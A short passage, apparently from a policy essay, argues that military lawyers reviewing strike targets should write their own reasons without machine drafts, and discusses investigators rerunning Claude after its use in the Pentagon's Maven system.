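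A stronger rule would require the lawyer to write the decisive reasons without a machine draft, stating why the object is a military target now, what evidence supports this, and why the expected harm is not excessive. A lawyer who had to name the evidence at Velin would probably have opened report 417. At five minutes a target, 300 targets would take 25 hours, or about three working days for one lawyer. Some lawyers would write a stock phrase every time, but an investigator could still question the lawyer who wrote it.

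Investigators may also need to rerun the model to test how it handled the files behind a strike. If Claude summarised any of the files behind the February strikes, they would need help from its supplier, which the Pentagon has labelled a security risk. The Pentagon has since removed Claude from Maven.
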